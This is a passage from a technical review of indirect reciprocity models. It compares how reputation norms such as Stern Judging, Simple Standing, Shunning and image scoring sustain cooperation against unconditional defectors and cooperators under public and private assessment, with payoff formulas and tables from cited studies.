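When defection can be hidden, donors can have a reason to punish even under a norm that lets them refuse without blame. Suppose observers approve of refusing to help a bad recipient but condemn helping one. A donor who only refuses may appear to have helped, whereas nobody mistakes punishment for help. Punishing is then worth its cost $\alpha$ if $q(1-\xi)(b+\beta) > \alpha$. In this example, the left side is 3.43 and the cost is 0.5.

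Kim and Murase found a similar advantage when reputations fade. Donors still help strangers but punish people they know to be bad, a principle Kim and Murase compare to "innocent until proven guilty". When errors are rare, the condition is that $q_f(b+\beta)$ exceeds both $c$ and $\alpha$, where $q_f$ is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. In the running example with $\beta = 2$, donors need to know one reputation in five instead of one in three.

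Fading also makes it less important to excuse refusals. Kim and Murase found 24 deterministic norms under which donors refuse to help bad recipients. Under some of these norms, donors get a bad reputation for refusing, yet the population still reaches full cooperation as errors vanish. These donors can regain their good reputation by helping a stranger, which stops bad reputations from spreading. If half of all reputations are unknown and observers misjudge 5% of the time, 91% of residents are in good standing under such a norm, compared with 50% under ordinary Shunning.

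Kim and Murase conclude that punishment works well against errors that don't reduce cooperation. Assessment errors and failed attempts to help reduce cooperation because they give bad reputations to people who meant well, and punishing those people lowers payoffs further.

### Punishment under other norms

Punishment can also make cooperation easier to sustain under the secondary sixteen, the lenient norms that otherwise need $b > 2c$. The general conditions of Glynatsi and colleagues show that punishing bad recipients relaxes this requirement to $b > 2c-\beta$ when errors are rare, as long as $b-c+\beta$ exceeds the cost of punishing. Some norms that meet their conditions for stable cooperation reward behaviour that most people would find perverse, by letting a bad donor regain a good reputation by punishing a good recipient.

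In a newer model, from Sasaki and Uchida's *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026), reciprocators help anyone after receiving help themselves. Otherwise they help good recipients and punish bad ones. ALLD players remain in the population permanently because they receive some of the unconditional help. Without punishment, the share of reciprocators settles at $(b-2c)/(b-c)$, or one half in the running example. Punishment raises this share, and it also raises the average payoff if $b/c$ is high and the target loses enough relative to what the punisher loses.

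The surviving defectors protect the reciprocators from unconditional cooperators (ALLC), who get bad reputations when they help defectors and so become targets too. Without defectors, ALLC could spread by chance, as in other models without errors. However, the model leaves out assessment errors, the main source of waste in the 2009 analysis, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result for noisy reputations.

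### Image scoring in groups of three

In a group, one decision affects several people, who may have different reputations. In *Three-person game facilitates indirect reciprocity under image scoring*, Suzuki and Akiyama studied discriminators who cooperate only if both other players have good reputations. Players who intended to cooperate failed to do so 1% of the time, and groups re-formed each round for an average of 20 rounds.

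In groups, unlike in pairs, these discriminators can resist both ALLD and ALLC when the cost-to-benefit ratio is moderate. A rare ALLC player keeps a good reputation but usually shares a group with two discriminators who have lost theirs. Each discriminator refuses to cooperate because the other has a bad reputation, so the ALLC player gets no benefit from them either. But without ALLC players, the discriminators all eventually get bad reputations and stop cooperating.

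Cooperation lasts only in a mixture of ALLC players and discriminators, which exists when $c/b$ is below about 0.4. The ALLC players maintain good reputations, and the discriminators keep out ALLD players. If chance reduces the number of discriminators, ALLD players increase for a while but then die out. When players interact in pairs, the same kind of disturbance eventually leads to a population of defectors.

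### All good, help; one bad, halt

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extended the search for stable norms to a three-player public goods game. Each player contributes either 1 point or nothing to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by $R$, between 1 and 3, and the three players share it equally. With $R = 2$, everyone earns 1 if all contribute, while a lone defector earns 4/3 and the two contributors earn 1/3 each.

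Norms and action rules can depend on a player's own reputation and on how many of the two co-players have good reputations, which gives 262,144 combinations. Wei and colleagues tested each combination against every mutant action rule, with a 2% rate for each of three errors: failing to contribute, wrongly assigning a good reputation and wrongly assigning a bad one.

| Multiplication factor $R$ | Cooperative stable pairs of norm and action rule |
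| --- | --- |
| 2 | 656 |
| 1.5 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 24 |

The 128 pairs that survive at $R = 1.1$ also achieve the highest cooperation at $R = 2$, with over 91% of the payoff from full cooperation. They share a rule that Wei and colleagues summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players with two good co-players should contribute, and observers judge them good if they do and bad if they don't. A good player with exactly one bad co-player should refuse to contribute, and keeps a good reputation by doing so. These requirements fix five of the norm's twelve entries and leave the other seven free, which gives $2^7 = 128$ norms.

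If the leading eight were extended to groups by refusing to contribute only when all co-players are bad, the rule would almost never affect a lone defector, though it might seem the more natural extension. A rare ALLD player almost always meets two good residents, each of whom sees one good co-player and one bad, so both contribute. The defector then earns $2R/3$, which for any $R$ below 3 is more than the $R-1$ residents earn when everyone contributes.

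Under the norm, observers must also excuse these refusals, and this matters more than in pairs. If observers condemned them, one bad player would cause two good players to get bad reputations in the next round, and bad reputations would multiply. Even if bad players always recover by contributing, observers must excuse more than half of justified refusals for rare bad reputations to die out. In pairs, excusing any positive share is enough when errors are sufficiently rare. If players in a group of ten refused whenever one co-player was bad, observers would have to excuse more than eight in nine justified refusals.

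Refusing in a group also hurts the good co-player. A mistaken bad mark leads two good players to withhold their contributions, and a failed contribution costs that contribution plus the two refusals that follow. For small errors, the cooperation rate is therefore about

$$1 - 3\mu_e - 2\mu_B,$$

where $\mu_e$ is the rate of failed contributions and $\mu_B$ the rate of mistaken bad reputations. The same rule also works in groups of four, where Wei and colleagues found 2,048 successful pairs.

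### Four classes of resistance to ALLD

The 128 norms are not equally good at keeping out ALLD. For small errors, the threshold is approximately

$$R > 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\mu_G + \gamma(\mu_e+\mu_B),$$

where $\mu_G$ is the rate of mistaken good reputations and $\gamma$ depends on the norm. Wei and colleagues used its four possible values to define four classes. The table gives the number of norms in each class, counted from the free entries, and the threshold when all error rates are 2%.

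| Class | $\gamma$ | Norms | $R$ must exceed about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 2 | 16 | 1.093 |
| II | 4/3 | 56 | 1.067 |
| III | 2/3 | 32 | 1.040 |
| IV | 0 | 24 | 1.013 |

The classes differ because a few residents lose their good reputations by accident, and ALLD players can benefit from how the norm handles groups that include them. Three features of a norm add to $\gamma$:

- Bad players regain a good reputation by refusing when one co-player is good and one is bad. This adds 4/3, because ALLD players can recover in the same way.
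- Bad players contribute in that situation to regain their reputation. This adds 2/3, because an ALLD player in the group shares the proceeds.
- Good players contribute when both co-players are bad. This also adds 2/3.

Class IV norms have none of these features. They still excuse good players who refuse a group with one bad member, but bad players can't restore their reputations in such a group, whatever they do. This excuse protects ALLD much less than one that every player can use.

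### When almost everyone is bad

If bad players cannot regain a good reputation, contributions can nearly stop when too many residents lose theirs. In the pairwise model, the share of good players settles at the same level whatever the starting point. In the three-player game, 12 of the 128 pairs, including six in class IV, can also settle in a state where nearly everyone is bad and almost no one contributes.

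Under these norms, bad players cannot regain a good reputation in a group where both co-players are bad. Under the strictest, they can do so only if both are good. For one such norm, suppose contributions never fail, and observers mistakenly assign bad reputations 5% of the time and good ones 0.01% of the time. The share of good players then rises to 94% if it starts above about 5.4%, and falls to about 0.2% if it starts lower. This collapse can happen without any ALLD players, when all residents follow a norm that would keep ALLD out if most of them were good.

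The trap requires very lopsided errors. In the case that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, it appeared only when mistaken bad reputations were more than 20 times as common as mistaken good ones. Mistaken good reputations help a few defectors, but they also let a population of bad players start cooperating again.

Strict standards can also fail when defectors are already common. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of ten in a population split equally between ALLC, ALLD and one of the leading eight. Players judged the rest of their group as a single recipient, which counted as good if enough of its members were good. When the required share was 90%, all nine others had to be good, so players almost always faced a bad group. More than 70% of ALLD players had good reputations under L3 to L6, which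 let bad donors recover by refusing bad recipients, but almost none did under L7 and L8, which don't allow this. Opinions in this model were private, so disagreement also affected the results. When strategies could evolve, a moderate standard supported the most cooperation.

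## When opinions differ: how the excuse can shelter defectors

Under public assessment, discriminators and ALLD players get equal credit for refusing bad recipients, because donors and observers always agree on who is bad. Under private assessment, a discriminator refuses only the people they think are bad, and an observer may disagree. An ALLD player refuses everyone, so any observer who thinks the recipient is bad will approve of the refusal.

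### One act, two verdicts

Suppose Dana is a donor, Rob is her recipient, and Olga and Otto are watching. Olga thinks Rob is good and Otto thinks he is bad. If neither observer makes a new mistake, they judge Dana as follows.

| Norm | If Dana helps: Olga, Otto | If Dana refuses: Olga, Otto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image scoring | good, good | bad, bad |
| Simple Standing | good, good | bad, good |
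| Stern Judging | good, bad | bad, good |
| Shunning | good, bad | bad, bad |

Image scoring does not depend on Rob's reputation, so Olga and Otto always agree about Dana. Under Simple Standing they agree only if she helps, and under Stern Judging they disagree whatever she does. Schmid and colleagues point out that such disagreements can multiply, because an observer's opinion of Dana affects how that observer judges the next person who helps or refuses her.

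If Dana is an ALLD player, the excuse gives her a good reputation with Otto under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging. If she is a discriminator who shares Olga's opinion of Rob, she helps him. Under Stern Judging she then gets a bad reputation with Otto, even though she followed the norm.

### What disagreement adds to the invasion condition

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, call the share of people who think well of a player that player's "goodness". Let $p$ be the average goodness of the residents and $H$ that of a rare ALLD player. Residents help with probability $p$ and receive help with the same probability, so they resist ALLD when

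$$p(b-c) > bH.$$

This looks the same as the condition for public reputations, but disagreement changes both $p$ and $H$. Consider a random donor and a random observer. Let $a$ be the chance that both think the recipient good, and $n$ the chance that both think the recipient bad. Let $d$ be the chance that only the donor thinks the recipient good, which equals the chance that only the observer does. Then $p = a + d$, and once opinions have settled,

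$$p = a\,R(G,C) + d\,R(B,C) + d\,R(G,D) + n\,R(B,D).$$

Here $R(Y,A)$ is again the chance of a good verdict after action $A$, but $Y$ is now the recipient's reputation in the observer's eyes. The ALLD player refuses everyone, so

$$H = (a+d)\,R(G,D) + (d+n)\,R(B,D).$$

The last terms no longer match. A resident gets credit for refusing a bad recipient only when donor and observer both think the recipient bad, which has probability $n$. The ALLD player gets it whenever the observer does, which has probability $d+n$. Substituting these equations into the payoffs gives the residents' lead over ALLD:

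$$a\,\{b[R(G,C)-R(G,D)]-c\} + d\,\{b[R(B,C)-R(B,D)]-c\}.$$

The first part is the condition from public assessment. The second part comes from residents who help someone the observer thinks is bad, and it depends on whether observers judge that help more favourably than a refusal. This comparison made no difference to ALLD when everyone agreed.

### How Stern Judging collapses

Let $e$ be the rate of assessment errors, and assume that everyone sees every act and that intended help never fails. Under Stern Judging, suppose a share $x$ of the population thinks the recipient good. If the donor helps, the people in that share approve and the others disapprove, apart from errors. The donor's new goodness is

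$$\tfrac12 + (1-2e)\,(x-\tfrac12).$$

If the donor refuses, the plus sign becomes a minus sign. Either way, the donor ends up closer to one half than the recipient was, by a factor of $1-2e$. After enough rounds, half the population thinks well of any given player, whatever that player does.

If everyone starts with a good reputation and donates once per round, a 5% error rate reduces average goodness to 69% after five rounds, 57% after ten and 51% after twenty. With a 1% error rate, it is still 84% after ten rounds but falls to 57% after fifty. Under public assessment, it would stay at 95% with the 5% error rate and 99% with the 1% error rate.

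Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, proved a more general version of this result. In their model, a random fraction of the population observes each act, and intended help can fail. They wrote one equation for the chance that a random person thinks well of another, and a second for the chance that two people both think well of the same person. The only possible solution is one half, because the other is above 1. The result holds if observers make any errors or miss some of the acts.

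Uchida and Sasaki simulated 100 people, with 99% of them seeing each act and an error rate of 1%. After 50 interactions, nearly everyone still agreed about each player. After 5,000, when each person had been the donor about 50 times, good and bad opinions were equally common and looked random.

Uchida and Sasaki explain that Stern Judging has no way to repair a disagreement. Later modellers have looked for ways to add one. In a model by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues, for example, observers also update their opinion of the recipient, and Kobe University (2026) reports that this brings opinions closer together.

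Once average goodness reaches one half, an ALLD player also has a goodness of one half. It receives help as often as the residents and never pays for any, so

$$\frac{b}{2} > \frac{b-c}{2}$$

at any benefit and any positive cost. In the running example ($b = 3$, $c = 1$), ALLD earns 1.50 per round and residents earn 1.00. Raising the benefit doesn't help the residents, because ALLD gains just as much from it. If everyone starts with good reputations and the error rate is 5%, ALLD earns more per round than the residents by the tenth round.

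Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found the same collapse under three of the other 15 second-order assessment rules. Under these three rules and Stern Judging, the verdict on a donor reverses when the recipient's reputation changes, whether the donor helped or refused. One of the three is the exact opposite of Stern Judging, but every player ends up with a goodness of one half under all four rules, so players' goodness does not reveal which of them the population uses.

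### Why Simple Standing still keeps out ALLD

Under Simple Standing, anyone who helps is good in the eyes of every observer who doesn't make a mistake. Disagreement about the recipient therefore disappears whenever the donor helps. When errors are rare, residents fall into three groups according to their last act as donor:

- Most residents, a share of about $1-2e$, helped someone. Their goodness is $1-e$.
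- A share of about $e$ mistakenly thought a widely respected recipient bad and refused. Almost everyone condemns them, so their goodness is about $2e$.
- Another share of about $e$ refused someone from the condemned group. Most observers excuse this, so their goodness is about $1-3e$.

Averaging over the groups gives $p \approx 1-2e$. Bad reputations don't spread any further, because people who refuse to cooperate with a player judged bad mostly keep their good reputations.

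A fraction of about $2e$ of observers consider an ALLD player good because they think its last recipient was bad, and another $e$ consider it good by mistake. Its goodness is therefore $H \approx 3e$. The excuse accounts for two thirds of that, compared with half under public assessment.

With $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $e = 0.05$, the payoffs are:

- Residents earn $0.90 \times 2 = 1.80$.
- ALLD earns $3 \times 0.15 = 0.45$.
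- ALLC has a goodness of $1-e$ and earns $3 \times 0.95 - 1 = 1.85$.

ALLC can invade the residents, but ALLD cannot. When payoffs are calculated exactly, ALLD's drops to 0.41, while the residents' and ALLC's stay at 1.80 and 1.85. Under public assessment with the same error rate, residents earned 1.90 and ALLC could not invade.

ALLC does better here because residents refuse about $2e$ of the time, and observers condemn about half of those refusals. Each refusal saves $c$, and each condemned refusal costs about $b$ in lost help. Compared with ALLC, residents therefore gain

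$$2ec - eb = e(2c-b),$$

which is positive only if $b < 2c$. Making errors rarer reduces the size of the difference but doesn't change its sign.

### What happens after ALLC invades

Under image scoring, ALLC spreads until ALLD earns as much as everyone else. The same calculation for Simple Standing gives a better result. Suppose discriminators make up a share $z$ of the population and ALLC players the rest. Only discriminators withhold help from people they think bad, so a condemned refusal costs $bz$ instead of $b$. Discriminators also have fewer condemned people to refuse, so they refuse about $e(1+z)$ of the time. The two types earn the same when

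$$bz = c(1+z), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad z = \frac{c}{b-c}.$$

In the running example, ALLC spreads until it makes up half the population. ALLC players and discriminators then both earn about 1.93 per round, while a rare ALLD player earns about 1.69. ALLD can invade only if the share of discriminators falls below about 40%.

Selection pushes the population back toward the even split, but weakly, because the payoff difference between discriminators and ALLC is proportional to the error rate. In a small population, chance could easily reduce discriminators from 50% to below 40%. Simple Standing still resists ALLD in this example after ALLC arrives, but by a smaller margin than when everyone is a discriminator.

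### Image scoring and Shunning

The table compares the four norms with $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and a 5% error rate, using exact values.

| | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging | Shunning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average goodness of residents, $p$ | 50% | 90.2% | 50% | 5.3% |
| Goodness of ALLD, $H$ | 5% | 13.8% | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that two people agree about a resident | 90.5% | 89.3% | 50% | 90.1% |
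| Residents earn | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| ALLD earns | 0.15 | 0.41 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| ALLC earns | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.50 | −0.71 |

Payoffs under image scoring are the same as under public assessment, because observers don't need an opinion of the recipient. ALLC can still invade, but ALLD can't. Both results reverse when $b/c$ falls below $1/(1-2e)$, which is 1.25 at a 10% error rate, so image scoring is never evolutionarily stable. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's calculations give the same threshold.

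Shunning changes much more, with residents in good standing half the time under public assessment but only about 5% of the time under private assessment. A donor can earn approval only by helping, and only from observers who think the recipient is good. As bad opinions spread, fewer people help and fewer observers approve of those who do. ALLD's goodness is exactly $e$, and the residents' is only about $e^2$ higher. At a 5% error rate, the benefit must be about 20 times the cost for residents to keep out ALLD.

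Private judgement doesn't always lead to disagreement. In *We both think you did wrong*, Krellner and Han (2023) also found that some norms produce high agreement, and that agreement can raise or lower reputations. Here, two people agree about a resident roughly 90% of the time under both Simple Standing and Shunning, but they mostly agree that the resident is good under Simple Standing and bad under Shunning.

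### Mutants that make mistakes

Of the 16 second-order rules in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's tests, only Simple Standing, Shunning, and ALLB, which judges everyone bad, could resist all the others. At a 10% error rate, Simple Standing was stable when $b/c$ was between 1.92 and 4.376, and Shunning when it was between 5.964 and 6.434. Simulations with 10,000 players confirmed the limits for Simple Standing.

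When the benefit-to-cost ratio of helping is below 1.92, mutants who judge by image scoring can invade Simple Standing. They disapprove of every refusal, including justified ones, so they consider more people bad and help less often (about 75% of the time, compared with about 82% for residents). At these low ratios, they save more by helping less than they lose.

The upper limit of 4.376 differs from the $b > 2c$ threshold for invasion by ALLC because the two results concern different mutants. The limit applies to ALLG, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's most generous mutant, which intends to judge everyone good but makes assessment errors. ALLG therefore mistakenly refuses some recipients, and observers condemn it for most of those refusals. A true ALLC player never makes these mistaken refusals. At a 10% error rate, ALLC can invade Simple Standing once $b/c$ exceeds 2.18, about half the limit for ALLG.

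As errors become rarer, the limit for ALLG rises and the limit for ALLC falls. At a 5% error rate, ALLG can invade only above about 6.4, while the limit for ALLC is 2.04. Simple Standing with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ is therefore stable against ALLG but not against ALLC.

The choice of mutants matters even more for Shunning. ALLB occasionally helps someone by mistake, which lowers its payoff on balance. A true ALLD player avoids this loss and, at a 10% error rate, can invade Shunning when $b/c$ is below about 10.4. Mutants who judge by image scoring can invade above 6.434, so Shunning has no stable range once true ALLD players are included.

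Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, searched all the moral rules in their model of private assessment and found many that were evolutionarily stable without errors, but none that remained stable with errors. A claim that a norm is stable under private assessment therefore needs to specify which mutants the norm resists and how the model treats errors.

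### The leading eight under private assessment

The other six of the leading eight are harder to analyse than Simple Standing and Stern Judging, because observers may also disagree about the donor's earlier reputation. Under L1 and L2, donors also act on their opinion of themselves.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, handled this by tracking how good others thought each player was and whether the player thought themselves good. They started with an arbitrary distribution of the two and recalculated it until it stopped changing. The results closely matched simulations of 501 players. They then worked out how often residents would help a rare ALLC or ALLD player and compared the payoffs.

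In the main analysis, players did the opposite of what they intended 3% of the time, and Fujimoto and Ohtsuki varied the rate of assessment errors. The mutants were true ALLC and ALLD players, who act without judging anyone, but their actions had the same 3% error rate. A separate analysis without action errors gave similar results.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki sorted the eight norms into three types. The table describes them when assessment errors are rare.

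| Type | Norms | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Cooperation among residents | Resistance to ALLD and ALLC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | L1, L3, L4, L7 | good | depends on the norm | close to 97% | resist both if $b/c$ is between about 1 and 2 |
| 2 | L2, L5 | bad | good | about 80% | resist both over a wider range |
| 3 | L6, L8 | bad | bad | 50% or less | ALLD always invades L6, and invades L8 unless $b/c$ is above roughly 5 to 10 |

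The 97% limit for L1, L3, L4 and L7 reflects the 3% of acts that go wrong. With a 10% assessment error rate, most residents under these norms had a goodness of about 90%, while almost everyone considered a small minority bad. Goodness varied more under L2 and L5, with the largest group at about 80%. Under L6 and L8, no group of widely respected players remained, and goodness clustered around one half under L6 and lower under L8.

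Fujimoto and Ohtsuki derived the range $1 < b/c < 2$ for L1, L3, L4 and L7 by assuming no action errors and very rare assessment errors. Under all four, residents earn about $(1-2e)(b-c)$ and ALLC earns about $(1-e)b-c$, which gives the upper limit of 2. The lower limit is 1 because ALLD earns almost nothing. With $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and a 5% error rate, their formulas give ALLD the following payoffs, compared with 1.80 for residents:

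- Under L7 (Staying), it earns 0.15, because observers disapprove when a bad donor refuses a bad recipient.
- Under L1 (Standing), it earns 0.30. Observers make the same judgement as under L7, but residents who think themselves bad help everyone, including ALLD.
- Under L3 (Simple Standing) and L4, it earns 0.45, because observers also excuse bad donors who refuse bad recipients.

Excusing bad donors therefore triples ALLD's payoff between L7 and L3, but ALLD still earns only a quarter of what residents earn.

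### Why the verdict on helping a bad recipient matters

Observers using L1, L3, L4 or L7 approve when a good donor helps a bad recipient, while those using L2, L5, L6 or L8 disapprove. This difference mattered little under public assessment, but under private assessment good donors often help a recipient they think is good without realising that some observers think the recipient is bad.

Suppose everyone in a large group thinks well of everyone else, except that Otto mistakenly thinks Rob is bad. Rob's next donor will probably be someone other than Otto and will help him. If helping bad recipients is considered bad under the norm, Otto then thinks badly of the donor too. Even if Otto forgives Rob the next time Rob helps someone, Otto still mistakenly thinks the donor is bad.

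Otto could also be chosen as Rob's donor. He would refuse, and nearly everyone would condemn him. In a group of 100, the chance of this is about one in 99, but it would create about 99 bad opinions, so it adds about one on average. A single mistaken opinion therefore leads to an average of two bad opinions in the next round. If the norm approves of helping bad recipients, Otto thinks well of anyone who helps Rob, and only his own possible refusal adds bad opinions. These soon disappear, because Otto can recover by helping and others can refuse him without blame.

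In *Second-order effects of mutation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, Mun and Baek (2023) identified the same entry in a model where reputations and help can take any value from zero to one. They started with full cooperation and introduced tiny disagreements, which grew under L2, L5, L6 and L8 but, to a first approximation, not under the other four. The growth rate depended only on that entry, the verdict on a good donor who helps a bad recipient.

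Growing disagreements don't always destroy cooperation, which stays at about 80% under L2 and L5. Under both norms, people approve when a bad donor helps a bad recipient. Suppose Otto thinks badly of several people. When one of them helps another, he thinks well of the helper again, which limits how far his bad opinions spread. Under L6 and L8, he disapproves of that help, so his bad opinions continue to spread. Mun and Baek also concluded that approving of help between two bad players makes a norm less sensitive to small changes in how some people judge.

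Disapproving of help for bad recipients, however, has the advantage of exposing unconditional cooperators (ALLC). If almost everyone thinks a recipient is bad, residents refuse to help and keep their good reputations. An ALLC player helps anyway and gets a bad reputation under L2 and L5, but keeps a good one under L1, L3, L4 and L7. This is why L2 and L5 resist ALLC at higher benefits. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki describe the choice as a trade-off between high cooperation and resistance to ALLC.

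All eight norms excuse a good donor who refuses a bad recipient, so this excuse can't explain why some of them fail against ALLD. Simple Standing and Stern Judging assess every refusal the same way. But Stern Judging also counts helping a bad recipient as bad, which leaves residents unable to agree about anyone's reputation, and ALLD then receives help as often as residents do.

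## Competition between norms and always-defect in evolving populations

A rare-mutant test compares payoffs when nearly everyone follows the same norm. It doesn't show how the population came to follow that norm, or how long the norm will last when people copy one another, try new strategies and sometimes copy the wrong person. Simple Standing can keep out ALLD under both public and private assessment, yet populations in several simulations hardly ever adopt it. One reason is that it excuses people who refuse to help bad recipients, which also excuses defectors when nearly everyone defects.

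### From a single mutant to a takeover

Most of the studies below use the same imitation process. At each step, a random player compares their own payoff with that of a random role model, and copies the role model's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(\pi_{\text{model}}-\pi_{\text{own}})}}.$$

The number $s$ is the strength of selection. With $s = 1$, a player has a 73% chance of copying someone who earns 1 point more, and a 27% chance of copying someone who earns 1 point less. Strategies that earn less can therefore spread by chance, especially in small populations.

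A single mutant's strategy eventually either dies out or takes over the whole population. The chance that it takes over is its fixation probability. For this process, it is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\prod_{j=1}^{i}e^{-s\Delta(j)}},$$

where $N$ is the population size and $\Delta(j)$ is the mutants' payoff lead over the residents when there are $j$ mutants. Each factor $e^{-s\Delta(j)}$ gives the odds that the number of mutants next falls instead of rising. If mutants and residents always earn the same, $\rho = 1/N$, or 2% in a population of 50. Modellers use this neutral value as a yardstick.

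The rare-mutant test depends only on the sign of $\Delta(1)$, while the fixation probability depends on the payoffs at every stage of the takeover. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population moves from one uniform state to another. The fixation probabilities then determine how much time it spends in each state. A norm that is unlikely to be displaced can still be rare if it is even less likely to displace others.

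### Starting from universal defection

With public assessment, a lone discriminator among ALLD players loses 0.5 points per round under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, which leave half the defectors in good standing. It loses only 0.05 points per round under image scoring and Shunning with a 5% error rate.

Now suppose discriminators have reached a share $z$ of the population. Let $g$ be the share of all players in good standing and $\mu$ the assessment error rate. The discriminators' lead over ALLD is

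$$g\,[\,bz(1-2\mu)-c\,].$$

This is negative below the usual tipping point, 37% in the running example ($b = 3$, $c = 1$). The loss below that point is multiplied by $g$, which rises from 50% to 61% under Simple Standing and Stern Judging as the population approaches the tipping point, and from 5% to 7.5% under image scoring and Shunning. Excusing refusals therefore makes the loss much larger without moving the tipping point.

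The next table applies the fixation formula to a population of 50 with $s = 1$, in which players can be discriminators, ALLC or ALLD. For each mix of strategies, it uses the reputations that a large population would settle at.

| | Image scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging | Shunning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that one discriminator takes over ALLD | 1 in 51 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 51 |
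| Chance that one ALLD player takes over discriminators | 1 in 7,000 | below 1 in 10 billion | below 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 7,000 |
| Chance that one ALLC player takes over discriminators | 2 in 5 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 350,000 | almost zero |
| Share of time everyone discriminates | 5% | 14% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| Share of time everyone plays ALLD | 93% | 86% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Average cooperation | 5% | 13% | 95% | 50% |

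Cooperation starts most easily under image scoring and Shunning, where a lone discriminator does almost as well as a neutral mutant. Under image scoring, cooperation doesn't last, because unconditional cooperators (ALLC) take over, followed by unconditional defectors (ALLD).

Under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, discriminators rarely take over an ALLD population, but once established they almost perfectly resist direct invasion by ALLD. Under Simple Standing, an ALLC player earns only 0.05 points less than a discriminator, so ALLC sometimes takes over by chance. A single ALLD player then replaces ALLC about 63% of the time, and cooperation doesn't return until a discriminator happens to take over again. Stern Judging makes this indirect invasion very unlikely because it also damages the reputations of players who help bad recipients. Both norms pass the rare-mutant test at the same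 benefit-to-cost ratio, but in this example Stern Judging keeps the population cooperating seven times as long as Simple Standing.

### Small populations with public reputations

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, did a fuller version of this calculation. They tracked how many players of each type were in good standing and included the fourth action rule, which is to help bad recipients and refuse good ones. They modeled populations of 5 to 130 people to cover typical hunter-gatherer communities. In the main setting, $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, 8% of intended help failed, and observers assigned the wrong reputation 1% of the time. People also misread an existing reputation 1% of the time, so information was not quite fully public.

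Stern Judging produced the most cooperation at every population size. Simple Standing did worse in small populations and caught up in large ones. Shunning made discriminators hard to displace, but most of them were in bad standing and refused to cooperate with one another. Always-defect (ALLD) dominated under image scoring, which generally produced the least cooperation except in very small populations.

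Under Stern Judging, populations spent about half their time using the discriminator's rule and half using its reverse, which is to help bad recipients and refuse good ones. Players cooperated in both cases. When everyone uses the reverse rule, players who help bad recipients are rated bad themselves and so keep receiving help; "good" and "bad" have only swapped meanings. Under Simple Standing, by contrast, ALLD could invade through the reverse rule as well as through ALLC.

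Failed attempts to help and wrongly assigned reputations increased cooperation under Simple Standing because they gave some recipients bad reputations. Unconditional cooperators (ALLC) lose payoff by helping these recipients, while discriminators refuse to help them. Cooperation fell under every norm when players misread reputations that others saw correctly.

### Selection between tribes

Santos and colleagues fixed the norm and let only the action rules evolve. García and Traulsen note that this is standard practice, although experiments show that people in the same population use different norms. Pacheco and colleagues had earlier let norms compete, but only between groups.

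One simulation had 64 tribes of 64 people. Everyone in a tribe used the same assessment rule, one of the 256 rules up to the third order, and reputations were public within the tribe. Each person could use any of the 16 action rules. In every generation, each person met every other member of the tribe once, and people with higher payoffs passed on their action rules more often. Assessment and implementation errors each occurred 0.1% of the time.

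Each pair of tribes had a 1% chance of conflict per generation. In one version, the tribe with the higher average payoff always won, while in others it was only more likely to win. The loser's assessment rule then moved toward the winner's, one entry at a time, and a few of the winner's members replaced members of the losing tribe. Without this migration, a tribe could remain stuck with uncooperative action rules.

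Pacheco and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each value of $b$, recording 1,000 generations of each after an initial 9,000. They counted an entry of the assessment rule as settled in a simulation if at least 98% of tribes shared it, and then took the verdict that had settled in a majority of simulations. The resulting rule was Stern Judging for every form of conflict they used. They acknowledge that letting the entries evolve separately is artificial, but it meant they didn't have to propose Stern Judging as a candidate.

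The design favours norms that keep a tribe's average payoff high for a long time. With errors this rare, an ALLC player under Simple Standing would lose only about 0.002 points per round, so ALLC could easily become common by chance, and defectors could then spread. Stern Judging gives tribes more protection against this. Disagreement also doesn't affect it, because every member of a tribe accepts the same verdict.

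### Each of the leading eight against ALLC and ALLD

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, removed that protection. Each player kept a private opinion of everyone, including themselves. In a population of 50, the donor and recipient always learned what the donor had done, and every other player saw it 90% of the time. Anyone who learned of the act mistook help for refusal, or the reverse, 5% of the time.

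Hilbe and colleagues tested each of the leading eight separately in competition with ALLC and ALLD, using the imitation process above with $s = 1$, $b = 5$ and $c = 1$. Schmid (2021) reprinted the study and its supporting results in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*. The table's first column of numbers comes from a separate simulation of 90 players, split equally among norm followers, ALLC and ALLD. The other columns describe the evolving population of 50.

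| Norm | Chance that a follower thinks an ALLD player good | Chance that one ALLC player takes over the norm | Chance that one follower takes over ALLD | Time spent at the norm | Time spent at ALLD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 (Standing) | 7.5% | 9.7% | 4.3% | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 10.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | 30.8% | 9.8% | below 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
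| L4 | 30.9% | 12.1% | below 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
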